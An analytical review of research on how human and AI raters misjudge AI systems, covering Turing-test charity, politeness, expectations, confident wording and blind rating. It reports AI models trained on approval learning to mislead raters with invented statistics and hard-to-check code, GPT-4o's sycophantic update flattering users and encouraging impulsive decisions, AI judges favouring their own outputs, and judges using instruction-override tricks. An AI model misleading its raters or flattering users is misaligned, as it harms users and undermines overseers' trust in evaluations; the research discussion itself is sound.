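There is good evidence that judges interpret flawed replies charitably, but the size of the effect depends on the design of the test. A judge who talks to only one hidden party and excuses every flaw will call every machine human, giving the machines a score of 100%. *Who are you* (2026) describes an online game with this one-party design, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when they faced a bot. They must have done better than 68% with people, so they leaned towards answering "human", as we would expect of charitable judges.

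A judge who must pick the human from a pair of one person and one machine, and who excuses every fault in both, can only guess, so the machine is picked half the time. Equal charity could therefore raise a poor program's win rate to 50% but no higher. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate requires something that favoured the model over the person.

The persona may explain why the model seemed more human than real people. A judge can attribute a curt or ignorant reply to a shy teenager's manner, and the real people had no such role. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if they had received the same instructions. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. It's hard to tell whether judges excused those mistakes or the mistakes were a good imitation, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish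 the two.

ELIZA's results suggest that judges' charity has limits. Judges rejected it in more than three-quarters of the short games and five-sixths of the long ones, which fits Weizenbaum's view that the illusion eventually collapses. Some judges who chose ELIZA as the human explained that it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen treat these explanations as evidence that judges were reasoning about how AI behaves rather than being gullible. That's fair, but ELIZA produces its replies from fill-in-the-blank templates, so judges who found it sarcastic were still reading the sarcasm into them.

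Judges asked easy questions at all three events, but for different reasons. In 1991 the rules required them to, and in 2014 the organisers asked for courtesy, whereas Jones and Bergen's judges could ask whatever they liked. In 61% of games they made small talk about daily life or personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. These judges may have been mistaken about which questions are hard, rather than going easy on the machine. Computers have been good at sums and chess for decades, so a judge could sensibly have expected emotions to be harder to fake.

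Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few judges did either, and those who did may just have been better judges. The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the online workers and were more accurate, but they were also more accurate with every type of question except one, which also suggests that the difference was in the judges. Testing whether the questions themselves matter would require assigning them to judges at random.

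Difficult factual questions may no longer help judges much. The camel question would have exposed Eugene, but a modern model can answer it, and a model that answers too well risks being judged a machine, as Cynthia Clay was in 1991. Jones and Bergen found that judges were especially accurate when they picked a witness as human for *not* knowing something, so the models' task had partly become to feign ignorance.

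### Would expert judges do better?

A rival explanation for the passes is that ordinary judges lack skill. Shieber reports that in 1991 people widely agreed that computer experts could easily pick out the programs, though nobody tested this formally. Aaronson's questions suggest that an expert could easily pick out Eugene too. But expertise didn't help the psychiatrists who couldn't identify PARRY or the robotics expert who accepted Eugene's evasions. These experts knew a relevant subject but had little chance to use their knowledge, or didn't try.

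It is still unclear whether expertise helps judges detect current language models. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted a judge's accuracy. But participants reported their own knowledge, and people who use ChatGPT every day haven't necessarily practised detecting it. The judges also received no feedback between rounds and no reward for being right. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts in AI or psychology, paying for accuracy and letting people practise with feedback. Until someone does this, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate can't show whether it would fool a determined specialist or won only because its judges didn't know how to probe it.

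Replacing human judges with AI models doesn't remove the tendency to mistake machines for people. *Human or Machine* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, compared people with nine AI models as judges. People classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly, while the models averaged 45% and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several of the models labelled most dialogues as conversations between two humans.

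Whether a pass rate overstates a model's ability depends on what the reader takes it to measure. GPT-4.5's result shows that ordinary people who spent a few minutes asking their own questions couldn't pick out the model when it played a suitable character. That is the right measure for someone worried about online fraud, because a fraudster's victims will also be trusting and make small talk. It doesn't establish that the model understands what it writes. Eugene's supporters similarly claimed too much when they presented a few minutes of polite chat as a milestone in artificial intelligence. A company would make the same mistake if its chatbot got through an afternoon of courteous red-teaming without failing and it took this as evidence that the chatbot could withstand an attacker.

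## How politeness and prior expectations shift ratings

The judges in the conversation tests judged what they read generously. Ratings can also depend on things other than the answer, such as who asks for the rating and what the rater has heard about the model. Politeness can make a rater lenient, and high expectations can make a rater lenient or charitable.

Researchers have tested how politeness and prior expectations shift people's ratings of computer tutors, robots and chatbots. The raters were not red-teaming or judging harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety ratings.

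### Rating a computer to its face

People usually praise a haircut when the hairdresser asks about it, but may tell a friend something different. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people treat computers with the same tact. In their first study, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical computer or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more favorable ratings than either of the other groups, and their answers varied less. A second study, also with 30 people, found the same result with computers that spoke.

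Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text-based procedure and describes it in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. The computer taught each participant 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave a 12-question test. It told everyone that they had got eight answers right. It also praised its own teaching as it went through the answers, which made the polite response obvious. Participants then rated how well adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm" described the sessions.

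Nass and his colleagues had removed almost everything that might make the computer seem like a person. It had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer" rather than "I". They concluded that people apply social rules to computers automatically, a theory known as "computers are social actors". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that people did this even when they denied that a computer deserved social treatment. If that's right, a company can't find out by asking its raters whether they are being polite.

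### Attempts to repeat the result

Heyselaar compared her results with a 1994 report from Nass's group on an experiment with only ten people in each condition. On an index out of 10, the average score was 5.6 when people answered on the computer they were rating and 4.5 when they answered on another one. That gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a social effect. With groups of ten, a gap has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so an experiment this small will miss most modest effects and exaggerate any it detects.

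Later experiments had more participants and weaker results. In *Media Equation Revisited*, Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009) had 63 people talk for ten minutes with Max, a life-sized animated man on a screen. Max then asked some of them to evaluate him, while others filled in a paper form, either facing Max or in another room. People evaluated Max more favorably when he asked the questions than when they filled in the form in front of him.

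However, the difference appeared only on the competence scale, one of four. If the scales were independent, comparing the groups on all four would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. The people who had left the room also did not differ significantly from those Max questioned. This is odd if politeness was the cause, since people should find it easiest to be frank about Max when he can't see them.

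An experiment with 107 students at a military university in Munich found no clear sign that people rate a robot more kindly when the robot itself asks for the rating, although robots should elicit more politeness than desktop computers do. Each student chatted for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, and then rated its likeability on a five-point scale. The average was 3.05 when Pepper collected the ratings, 2.78 when a different robot did and 3.09 when a tablet did. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the highest average came from the tablet, which should have drawn the frankest answers. The chat covered harmless subjects such as pets and favourite colours, so the students may have had no criticism to hide.

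Heyselaar's own experiment was the closest to the original. She followed the published scripts with 132 people in the Netherlands, and the average score was 5.7 whether they answered on the same computer or a different one. Answers varied about equally in both groups. The margin of error was roughly a third of a standard deviation, so the result rules out an effect near the size of the original but not a small one.

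Heyselaar suggests that people are polite to technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, Nass's participants used computers mainly for email and word processing, and a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was a novelty. She cites later experiments in which people responded socially to technology that was new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005.

The Munich result counts against this explanation. Only five of the 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment before, so chatting with Pepper was presumably new to most of them, but it still didn't make them noticeably kinder. A simpler explanation is that the effect was much smaller than it looked in groups of ten, or that there was no effect.

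Heyselaar also raises the possibility that her participants were polite to both computers, because people now assume that computers share data over the internet. The scores are compatible with this, since both of her groups gave 5.7, close to the 5.6 of the supposedly polite group in 1994 and well above the 4.5 of the frank one. But Dutch participants in 2022 may also have liked the tutor more than Stanford undergraduates did three decades earlier. A group that answered on paper would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Heyselaar left out that part of the original design.

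### Are people polite to chatbots?

None of these experiments used a large language model. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the original research used fixed-rule computers that people typically used once, whereas current chatbots adapt to their users over time. Chatbots also say "I", apologise for mistakes and thank people for corrections, all of which the original script avoided. Heyselaar thinks chatbots may still be new enough to produce the effect, though this may not last another generation.

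Any such effect may be modest. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer, so people seem to extend less courtesy to machines than to each other.

People's tone towards chatbots also suggests that few worry about the chatbots' feelings. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an AI model to label how users addressed Claude in 249,834 conversations from its consumer website. The model labelled 81.5% of the conversations blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential.

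The figure for bluntness sounds harsher than it is because Shao and colleagues defined a blunt user as one who makes "terse commands or bare requests" without softening them or acknowledging the chatbot's replies. "Translate this into French" could therefore count as blunt. The label is also hard to distinguish from "neutral", which also covers messages without the usual polite phrases, and the researchers had checked each of their labelling schemes by hand on only ten conversations. The more robust finding is that users were polite or deferential in only about 6% of conversations.

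Politeness may also wear off. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness towards an AI declined over a session.

But a user who types "shorter" ten times in a row might still click the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks whether it helped. Nass's participants didn't say "please" to the computer either, and their politeness showed only in the scores they gave it. A company could test whether its users rate politely too by asking a random half for a rating inside the chat and the other half on a separate form that doesn't come from the chatbot.

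Politeness towards the model probably has little effect on most paid preference ratings. Raters usually enter their ratings on a separate form instead of giving them to the model. They also compare two answers, so equal kindness to both cancels out. Politeness is more likely to distort satisfaction ratings when a chatbot asks users to rate it.

### Agreeable users

Some people may rate more generously than others regardless of who is asking. Psychologists call the personality trait of being sympathetic, cooperative and considerate "agreeableness". *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) measured it with an experimental chatbot that told users a story about a party and asked questions along the way, such as whether they would have gone to check on a guest who looked sad. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

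Among the 195 users whose answers the researchers could score, the more agreeable ones gave higher ratings. The link was statistically significant but weak, with agreeableness and extraversion together explaining 4.5% of the variation in ratings. Personal traits explained similarly little of the variation in the PluriHarms harm scores. The measure of agreeableness was also rough because it used two questions. More agreeable users may have had better conversations, rather than rating the same conversation more generously.

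Which users were counted had a more visible effect on the average rating. The chatbot offered the story to 760 users, but only 307 of them rated their conversation. Those who had agreed to hear the story gave an average of 3.63, and those who had declined gave 3.00. If the developers had counted only the users who accepted, they would have reported 3.63 for the chatbot instead of about 3.48, the average across everyone who left a rating. Users who were already enjoying the conversation were probably more willing to hear a story, so the gap doesn't show that the story itself made them rate more generously.

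Differences between raters distort comparisons most when each model has its own group of raters. If agreeable people test one chatbot and harsher people test another, the first will look better than it is. When the same people rate both chatbots, much of this distortion disappears.

### What users hear before they start

Most people have heard something about a model before they use it, whether from an advertisement, a leaderboard or a colleague. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) separated a model's reputation from its ability by telling people they were using one model and often giving them another.

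The researchers used three GPT models and three Claude models, with a weak, a middling and a strong one in each family. Before starting, every participant saw a page that named a model and showed its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity alongside those of others in its family. The researchers paired each real model with each of the three descriptions in its family. Each of the 18 combinations had nine participants, for a total of 162 crowdworkers in the United States.

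Participants then worked with the chatbot on three tasks. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a job selling office furniture, and made up funny phrases from sets of letters. Each task took at least five minutes, and the best entry in each earned a $10 bonus. Participants rated the chatbot before and after the session, on one scale for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence.

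| Group (54 people each) | Real models they used | Usefulness and ease before use (1–5) | Intelligence before use (1–7) | Change after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold: description better than the real model | Two-thirds weak, one-third middling | 4.21 | 5.46 | Down |
| Matched: accurate description | Equal mix | 4.05 | 5.33 | Slightly down |
| Undersold: description worse than the real model | One-third middling, two-thirds strong | 3.96 | 4.79 | Up |

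Before participants used the model, ratings from the oversold and undersold groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. Describing the model as better than it was barely raised its intelligence rating compared with an accurate description, while describing it as worse lowered the rating noticeably. Frequent chatbot users were no less susceptible to these descriptions than other participants.

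The paper's procedure section puts the first ratings before the page about the model, but elsewhere the paper says that participants saw the page first. If the ratings came first, the page could not have caused the gap before use. A difference as large as the one for intelligence would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the procedure section probably has the order wrong.

After using the model, oversold users lowered their ratings and undersold users raised them. The less accurate the description, the larger the correction. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. The size of the remaining gap is unclear because they give each group's average change but not its average rating after use. They also do not test whether the gap could be due to chance.

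The groups also had different models, because nobody can undersell the weakest model or oversell the strongest. Some of the correction was a fair response to a real difference in quality. That difference also makes any remaining gap more striking, since users whose models were oversold would have ended the session with higher opinions of worse models.

GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric, and work done with models that were actually stronger got higher scores. The description had no statistically significant effect on quality, though a small effect is still possible. GPT-5's scores were a noisy measure of quality, since they agreed only modestly with human raters' scores, about as well as the human raters' scores agreed with each other.

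The description did affect how people worked, at least on the task with the letters. Oversold users sent more and shorter messages, mostly plain commands, and submitted phrases closer to the chatbot's own wording. Undersold users wrote longer messages and built more on its suggestions. The effect may have appeared on this task because it was the most open-ended, or because it always came last and the effect needed time to grow. A red-teamer's expectations might likewise affect the probes they write as well as the ratings they give. Someone who has heard that a model is very safe could give up early or take it as a challenge, and the experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

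The researchers also looked for what predicted the change in each person's opinion of the model. People raised their ratings if they felt more capable after working with the model, or if it had met or exceeded their expectations. The quality of the finished work did not predict the change. The link with expectations is not very surprising, because the ratings before use were largely statements of what people expected, so someone who says the model exceeded expectations will tend to rate it higher afterwards.

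Morabito and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. Their participants gave an overall impression of one named model, while leaderboard voters compare answers from unnamed ones. The finding applies more directly to customer surveys and product reviews, where people know what they are rating.

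### When a label lowers the rating

In *Human bias in the face of AI*, which Morabito and colleagues cite, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that people rate text lower when it is labelled as AI-generated, regardless of its quality. Unlike leniency, this penalty makes a model look less capable than it is.

The two results are compatible if labels affect ratings by leading raters to make a comparison. Morabito and colleagues used a page that ranked a model against other models, so a prestigious name could only help the model. The label "AI-generated" leads raters to compare the text with a human's writing, and people who think of machine writing as low-effort or insincere will rate it lower. Neither team varied both kinds of label together, so this explanation is untested.

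If it is right, the direction of the error depends on what a company is comparing. Suppose the company wants to know whether its chatbot can write to a landlord about a deposit as well as a solicitor can. Raters who know which letter the chatbot wrote may rate it lower, and the company will underestimate its product. If the company instead compares its chatbot with a competitor's, any penalty for being written by AI applies to both letters, but the one from the better-known brand still has an advantage.

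Suppose two models write equally good answers, but a famous name adds half a point to one model's score on the reward model's scale. Under the logistic formula for preference ratings, the probability that a rater prefers the famous model is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to favour whatever features distinguish the famous model's answers, even if those features don't help the user.

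A good reputation probably helps a model most when raters judge quickly and can't easily check its output. With longer use, they have more chances to be disappointed. On the letters task, users were more likely to report that the model had exceeded their expectations when it had been undersold than when it had been oversold, so some of the advantage of overselling may disappear once people have seen the model fail.

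By the same reasoning, prior expectations could make harm ratings more lenient or harsher. A rater who has heard that a company is careful about safety might assume that the sentence about switching off the phone alert was innocent, while one who distrusts AI in general might fail the same reply. Morabito and colleagues measured usefulness and intelligence rather than safety, so their experiment doesn't directly support either prediction.

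### What blind rating removes

In blind rating, raters don't know who or what produced an answer, so they can't mark it up for a famous name or down for being AI-made unless they guess its origin. Blinding doesn't correct for differences in how agreeable raters are, and it does little about politeness if the chatbot still asks people to rate it. It also doesn't hide features of the answer itself, such as confident wording.

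Much of the recent evidence on blinding comes from AI models acting as judges, so it applies directly to automated marking but only indirectly to people. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports a test where AI judges saw text with true or false labels for the model that wrote it. The label "Claude" raised scores no matter which model wrote the text, and "Gemini" lowered them. False labels shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12, enough to reverse some rankings.

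Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether hiding authorship stops AI judges from favouring their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges rating blind showed no significant preference for their own work after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the work and each judge's strictness. Adding authorship labels changed the scores they gave identical material. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked medical answers and clearly favoured their own models even when the models weren't named. Naming the models weakened this favouritism by about 8%.

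The difference probably arose because judges in the first experiment evaluated selections that models had made, which removed each model's writing style, whereas the medical answers kept their style and formatting. A judge may prefer its own style without knowing whose it is. Human voters can also recognise a chatbot they use every day from its writing. Morabito and colleagues accept that hiding a model's name works only if users can't identify the model from its answers.

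## Confident wording and the errors raters miss

Even when raters don't know which model wrote an answer, they may trust a wrong answer because it sounds confident. If they approve it, they may have noticed the error and forgiven it, or they may have missed it. Telling raters to be stricter only helps with errors they noticed.

Researchers have studied confident wording and missed errors with people who rated chatbot answers, computer programs and translations. None of these raters were red-teaming, and few were judging harm, so the results are indirect evidence about safety ratings.

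### Assertive answers and factual errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to change how confident language models' answers sounded. They asked five models to summarise articles, describe products and explain how to do things. One instruction told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. Another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two others asked for complex or childlike language, and some requests had no style instruction.

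Crowdworkers saw the answers without the instructions and marked each answer for factual errors and other faults. The researchers marked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
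| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd raters reported fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, while the researchers found more. A company that relied on the crowd raters would have concluded that telling its model to sound like an expert had halved the model's factual errors.

The researchers' own figures are rough. Their 300 answers covered five styles, or about 60 each, so 24.6% is about 14 answers and 12.5% is about six. The true error rate may not have risen with assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. They also accept that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what the experiment was about. But neither the small samples nor the possible bias can easily explain why they found errors in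 a quarter of the assertive answers while the crowd found them in only about one in 45.

Complex language seems to have misled crowdworkers much less than a confident tone did. They marked factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones.

Raters probably missed most of these errors rather than forgiving them. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They were paid £0.60 per pair of answers and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of fault. A confident tone may have made raters less inclined to look anything up. The researchers could have tested this with a record of raters' searches, but they report none.

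Missed repetition is harder to explain that way because raters can see it without looking anything up. The crowd marked it in 1.2% of the assertive answers, and the researchers marked it in 10.5%. Some raters may have noticed a repeated phrase and not minded, which would be leniency, or not thought that it counted, which would be an honest disagreement about the rubric.

In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written to a different request. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, although their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression had affected their marks for facts, which suggests that a good impression from a confident tone could also affect them.

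Overall scores obscured factual errors even more. A separate group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered their scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Raters who first went through the list of faults gave scores that followed those faults more closely. The list may have drawn their attention to errors they would otherwise have missed, or they may just have wanted their scores to match the boxes they had ticked.

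These results come from models that are now obsolete, but assertive wording still sways AI judges. In a test reported in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers made one of two candidate answers sound more confident. With an ordinary prompt, the judges' verdicts shifted towards that answer by about 4 to 11 percentage points. One alternative prompting method reduced the shift to 2 points or less, while another increased it to between 8 and 14 points.

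Hosking and colleagues couldn't study harmful answers because fewer than 1% of the outputs contained any harm. In red-teaming, the effect of confident wording would depend on the rubric. If a rubric counts instructions for building a bomb as a violation only when they would work, a rater who believes confidently worded instructions that wouldn't work will record a false violation, and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

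### Can raters explain their choices?

People can give sincere reasons for choices they never made, so asking raters why they passed a faulty answer may not reveal the real reason. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps.

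One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Some participants were less completely fooled than the 9% suggests. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and some of the justifications matched the original choice rather than the text on the page. Those participants may have noticed something odd and not bothered to object. The swaps show that a rater may base an explanation on whatever is on the screen, including an error the rater hadn't noticed before, but because they came after people had chosen, they don't show that the choices themselves were poor.

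### When models train on people's approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on people's approval teaches it to write convincing wrong answers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training with a reward model.

In a reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of the answers. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. The raters didn't know whether they were judging a model from before or after the training.

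The reward came from a stand-in for human approval rather than from these raters. For reading tasks, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on ratings of the same kind of task and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. For programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

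| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models at either task, but people approved of their work more often afterward. In the reading task, raters then approved more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

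The raters had good reason not to be lenient. In the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and they used the full three minutes before and after the model's training. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Since the raters were trying this hard, those who approved wrong answers had probably missed the errors.

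The errors had also become harder to find. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, while the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its code was easier to read and its faults easier to spot.

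Some of the approvals in the programming task may have been guesses, because an undecided rater lost no money by picking an answer. A rater who declared uncertainty earned $2, while one who leaned towards an answer with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the training setup produced much of the effect. They found that the code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The model in training therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model, which was given no passage at all, couldn't check the answers, so it could only reward persuasive arguments. When they repeated the training in their own version of this setup, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about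 98% of the time.

They then reran one of the reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. But they didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problems, a less serious fault.

Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies also cut long texts during training, and that real raters with little time can't check long documents. The second argument would justify hiding the passage from the reward model, but not hiding most of it from the model answering the question.

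The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't explain the raters' mistakes. They approved around two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers even though they had the whole passage to check against.

### Crowdworkers and professional translators

Raters with more knowledge might catch more of the errors. The best evidence comes from machine translation, where the choice of raters once helped support a claim that computers could translate as well as people.

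In 2018 researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as a professional did. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored both sets of translations, and the scores did not differ significantly. But *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the raters couldn't see errors that show up only across sentences. If a system spells a person's name two ways in neighbouring sentences, each sentence can look fine alone.

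For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators rescore translations from WMT 2020, an annual translation competition. They read whole documents and marked every error, with five penalty points for most major errors and one for most minor ones. The competition's crowdworkers had ranked a human translation from Chinese last of the nine entries they rated, but the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation. The lower-ranked human translation averaged 3.62 penalty points per segment, compared with 5.03 for the best machine translation.

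The reversal was only partly due to expertise. The competition's crowdworkers had compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original, and they hadn't marked individual errors. Freitag and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers and professionals score the same translations on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. The table shows some of the English-to-German results.

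| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Lowest-ranked machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |

Crowdworkers scored the machine translations well above the professionals' mark but scored the human translation close to it. Uniform generosity would have raised both scores. The machine translations contained more errors, so this pattern is what we would expect if the crowd missed many of the errors. But raters who noticed every error and took off too little for each would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone can't rule out leniency. The pattern was also weaker for Chinese to English, where the crowd scored human translations about 0.75 points higher than the professionals did and machine translations about 1 point higher.

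Raters can also miss good work. One English-to-German entry was a human translation that linguists had rephrased as freely as possible. The competition's raters for this language pair, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten, but the professionals who marked errors ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think less careful raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

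The study shows that a claim of human-level quality can depend on who rates the translations and what they can check. The systems are old, so the results don't show how good machine translation is now.

Expertise seems to matter less when people rate ordinary conversation. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024), four groups of raters assessed four chatbots. Scores on a rating scale differed only slightly between groups, although raters who knew more about chatbots sometimes disagreed with those who knew less. This makes sense because people need no special knowledge to tell whether a chat was pleasant, whereas they need to know both languages to spot a mistranslation.

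Choices between two chatbots depended more on which group did the rating. That matters for public leaderboards, which can't easily control who votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) found that if 10% of votes came from careless or malicious voters, models could move by up to five places.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Before the release, users had rated the update well, but some expert testers had expressed doubts. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, supported their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

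OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the decision to launch. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

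The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's experts, who talk to each new model before launch, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them had explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, so it had only the experts' impressions to weigh against the favourable figures. It chose to trust the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

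Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it, so these users' ratings don't fit neatly into either forgiven or missed errors. Enjoying flattery is a preference, and the users had no rubric telling them to rate anything else. The mistake was to treat their enjoyment as evidence that the model was good for them. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person encouraged to quit a job may rate the reply highly that evening and regret the decision a month later.

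Other users probably missed something. A single agreeable reply can look like ordinary kindness, and the pattern may become obvious only after many conversations. The expert testers had more experience with how the model should behave, which may be why some of them sensed a change.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let poor behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. This makes sense, but the case doesn't show how much weight experts' vague doubts deserve. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, how strongly users preferred the update, or how often experts had felt uneasy about earlier models that turned out fine. If they had doubts about every release, blocking each one would have been unreasonable.

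The expert testing wasn't red-teaming. OpenAI's safety tests at the time focused mostly on harm from malicious users, but this update put ordinary users asking for advice at risk.

### A polite chatbot that misled fewer people

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that people accepted fewer errors from a polite chatbot than from a neutral one. If pleasant wording simply made people more charitable, they would have accepted more.

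In the study, 196 students took a difficult quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. A neutral chatbot helped 68 of them, a polite one helped 52, and the rest had no help. For nine of the questions, the chatbot gave a false but plausible answer that was among the options. For example, it credited Hearst Castle, a Californian mansion designed by Julia Morgan, to an invented Italian immigrant.

Students with the polite chatbot chose its false answers less often than students with the neutral one did. The paper reports rates of 20% and 25% for false answers, and 62% and 64% for true answers. It describes these as the percentages of false and true answers that students chose, but the quiz scores rule that out. Because rejecting a true answer means getting the question wrong, students who chose 62% of the true answers and 20% of the false ones could have scored at most 67%, but the polite chatbot's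 group averaged 69%.

The figures do fit if they are shares of all 30 questions. Students using the neutral chatbot would then have accepted about 7.5 of its nine false answers (83%), and those using the polite one about six (67%). Both groups would have accepted about 90% of the true answers.

The correction makes the benefit of politeness larger. Using the corrected averages, the sensitivity measure d′ is about 0.8 for the polite group and 0.4 for the neutral group, so the polite group was still better at telling true answers from false ones. Pak and colleagues report that both groups of students were slightly cautious, the polite group more so, but under the corrected averages both groups leaned strongly towards believing the chatbot.

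The students probably didn't accept the false answers out of leniency, because they were trying to get a good grade. They mostly didn't know the answers, and those without help got only 39% of the questions right. Students also rated the polite and neutral versions of the chatbot about equally for quality, expertise and trust.

Pak and colleagues suggest that polite wording made students pay more attention, since the polite group found the quiz more mentally demanding. They acknowledge that the novelty of a polite chatbot could have had the same effect. Earlier studies of polite machines had mixed results. In a 2004 flight-simulator study, people trusted polite but unreliable automation about as much as rude but reliable automation, which fits the charity explanation better.

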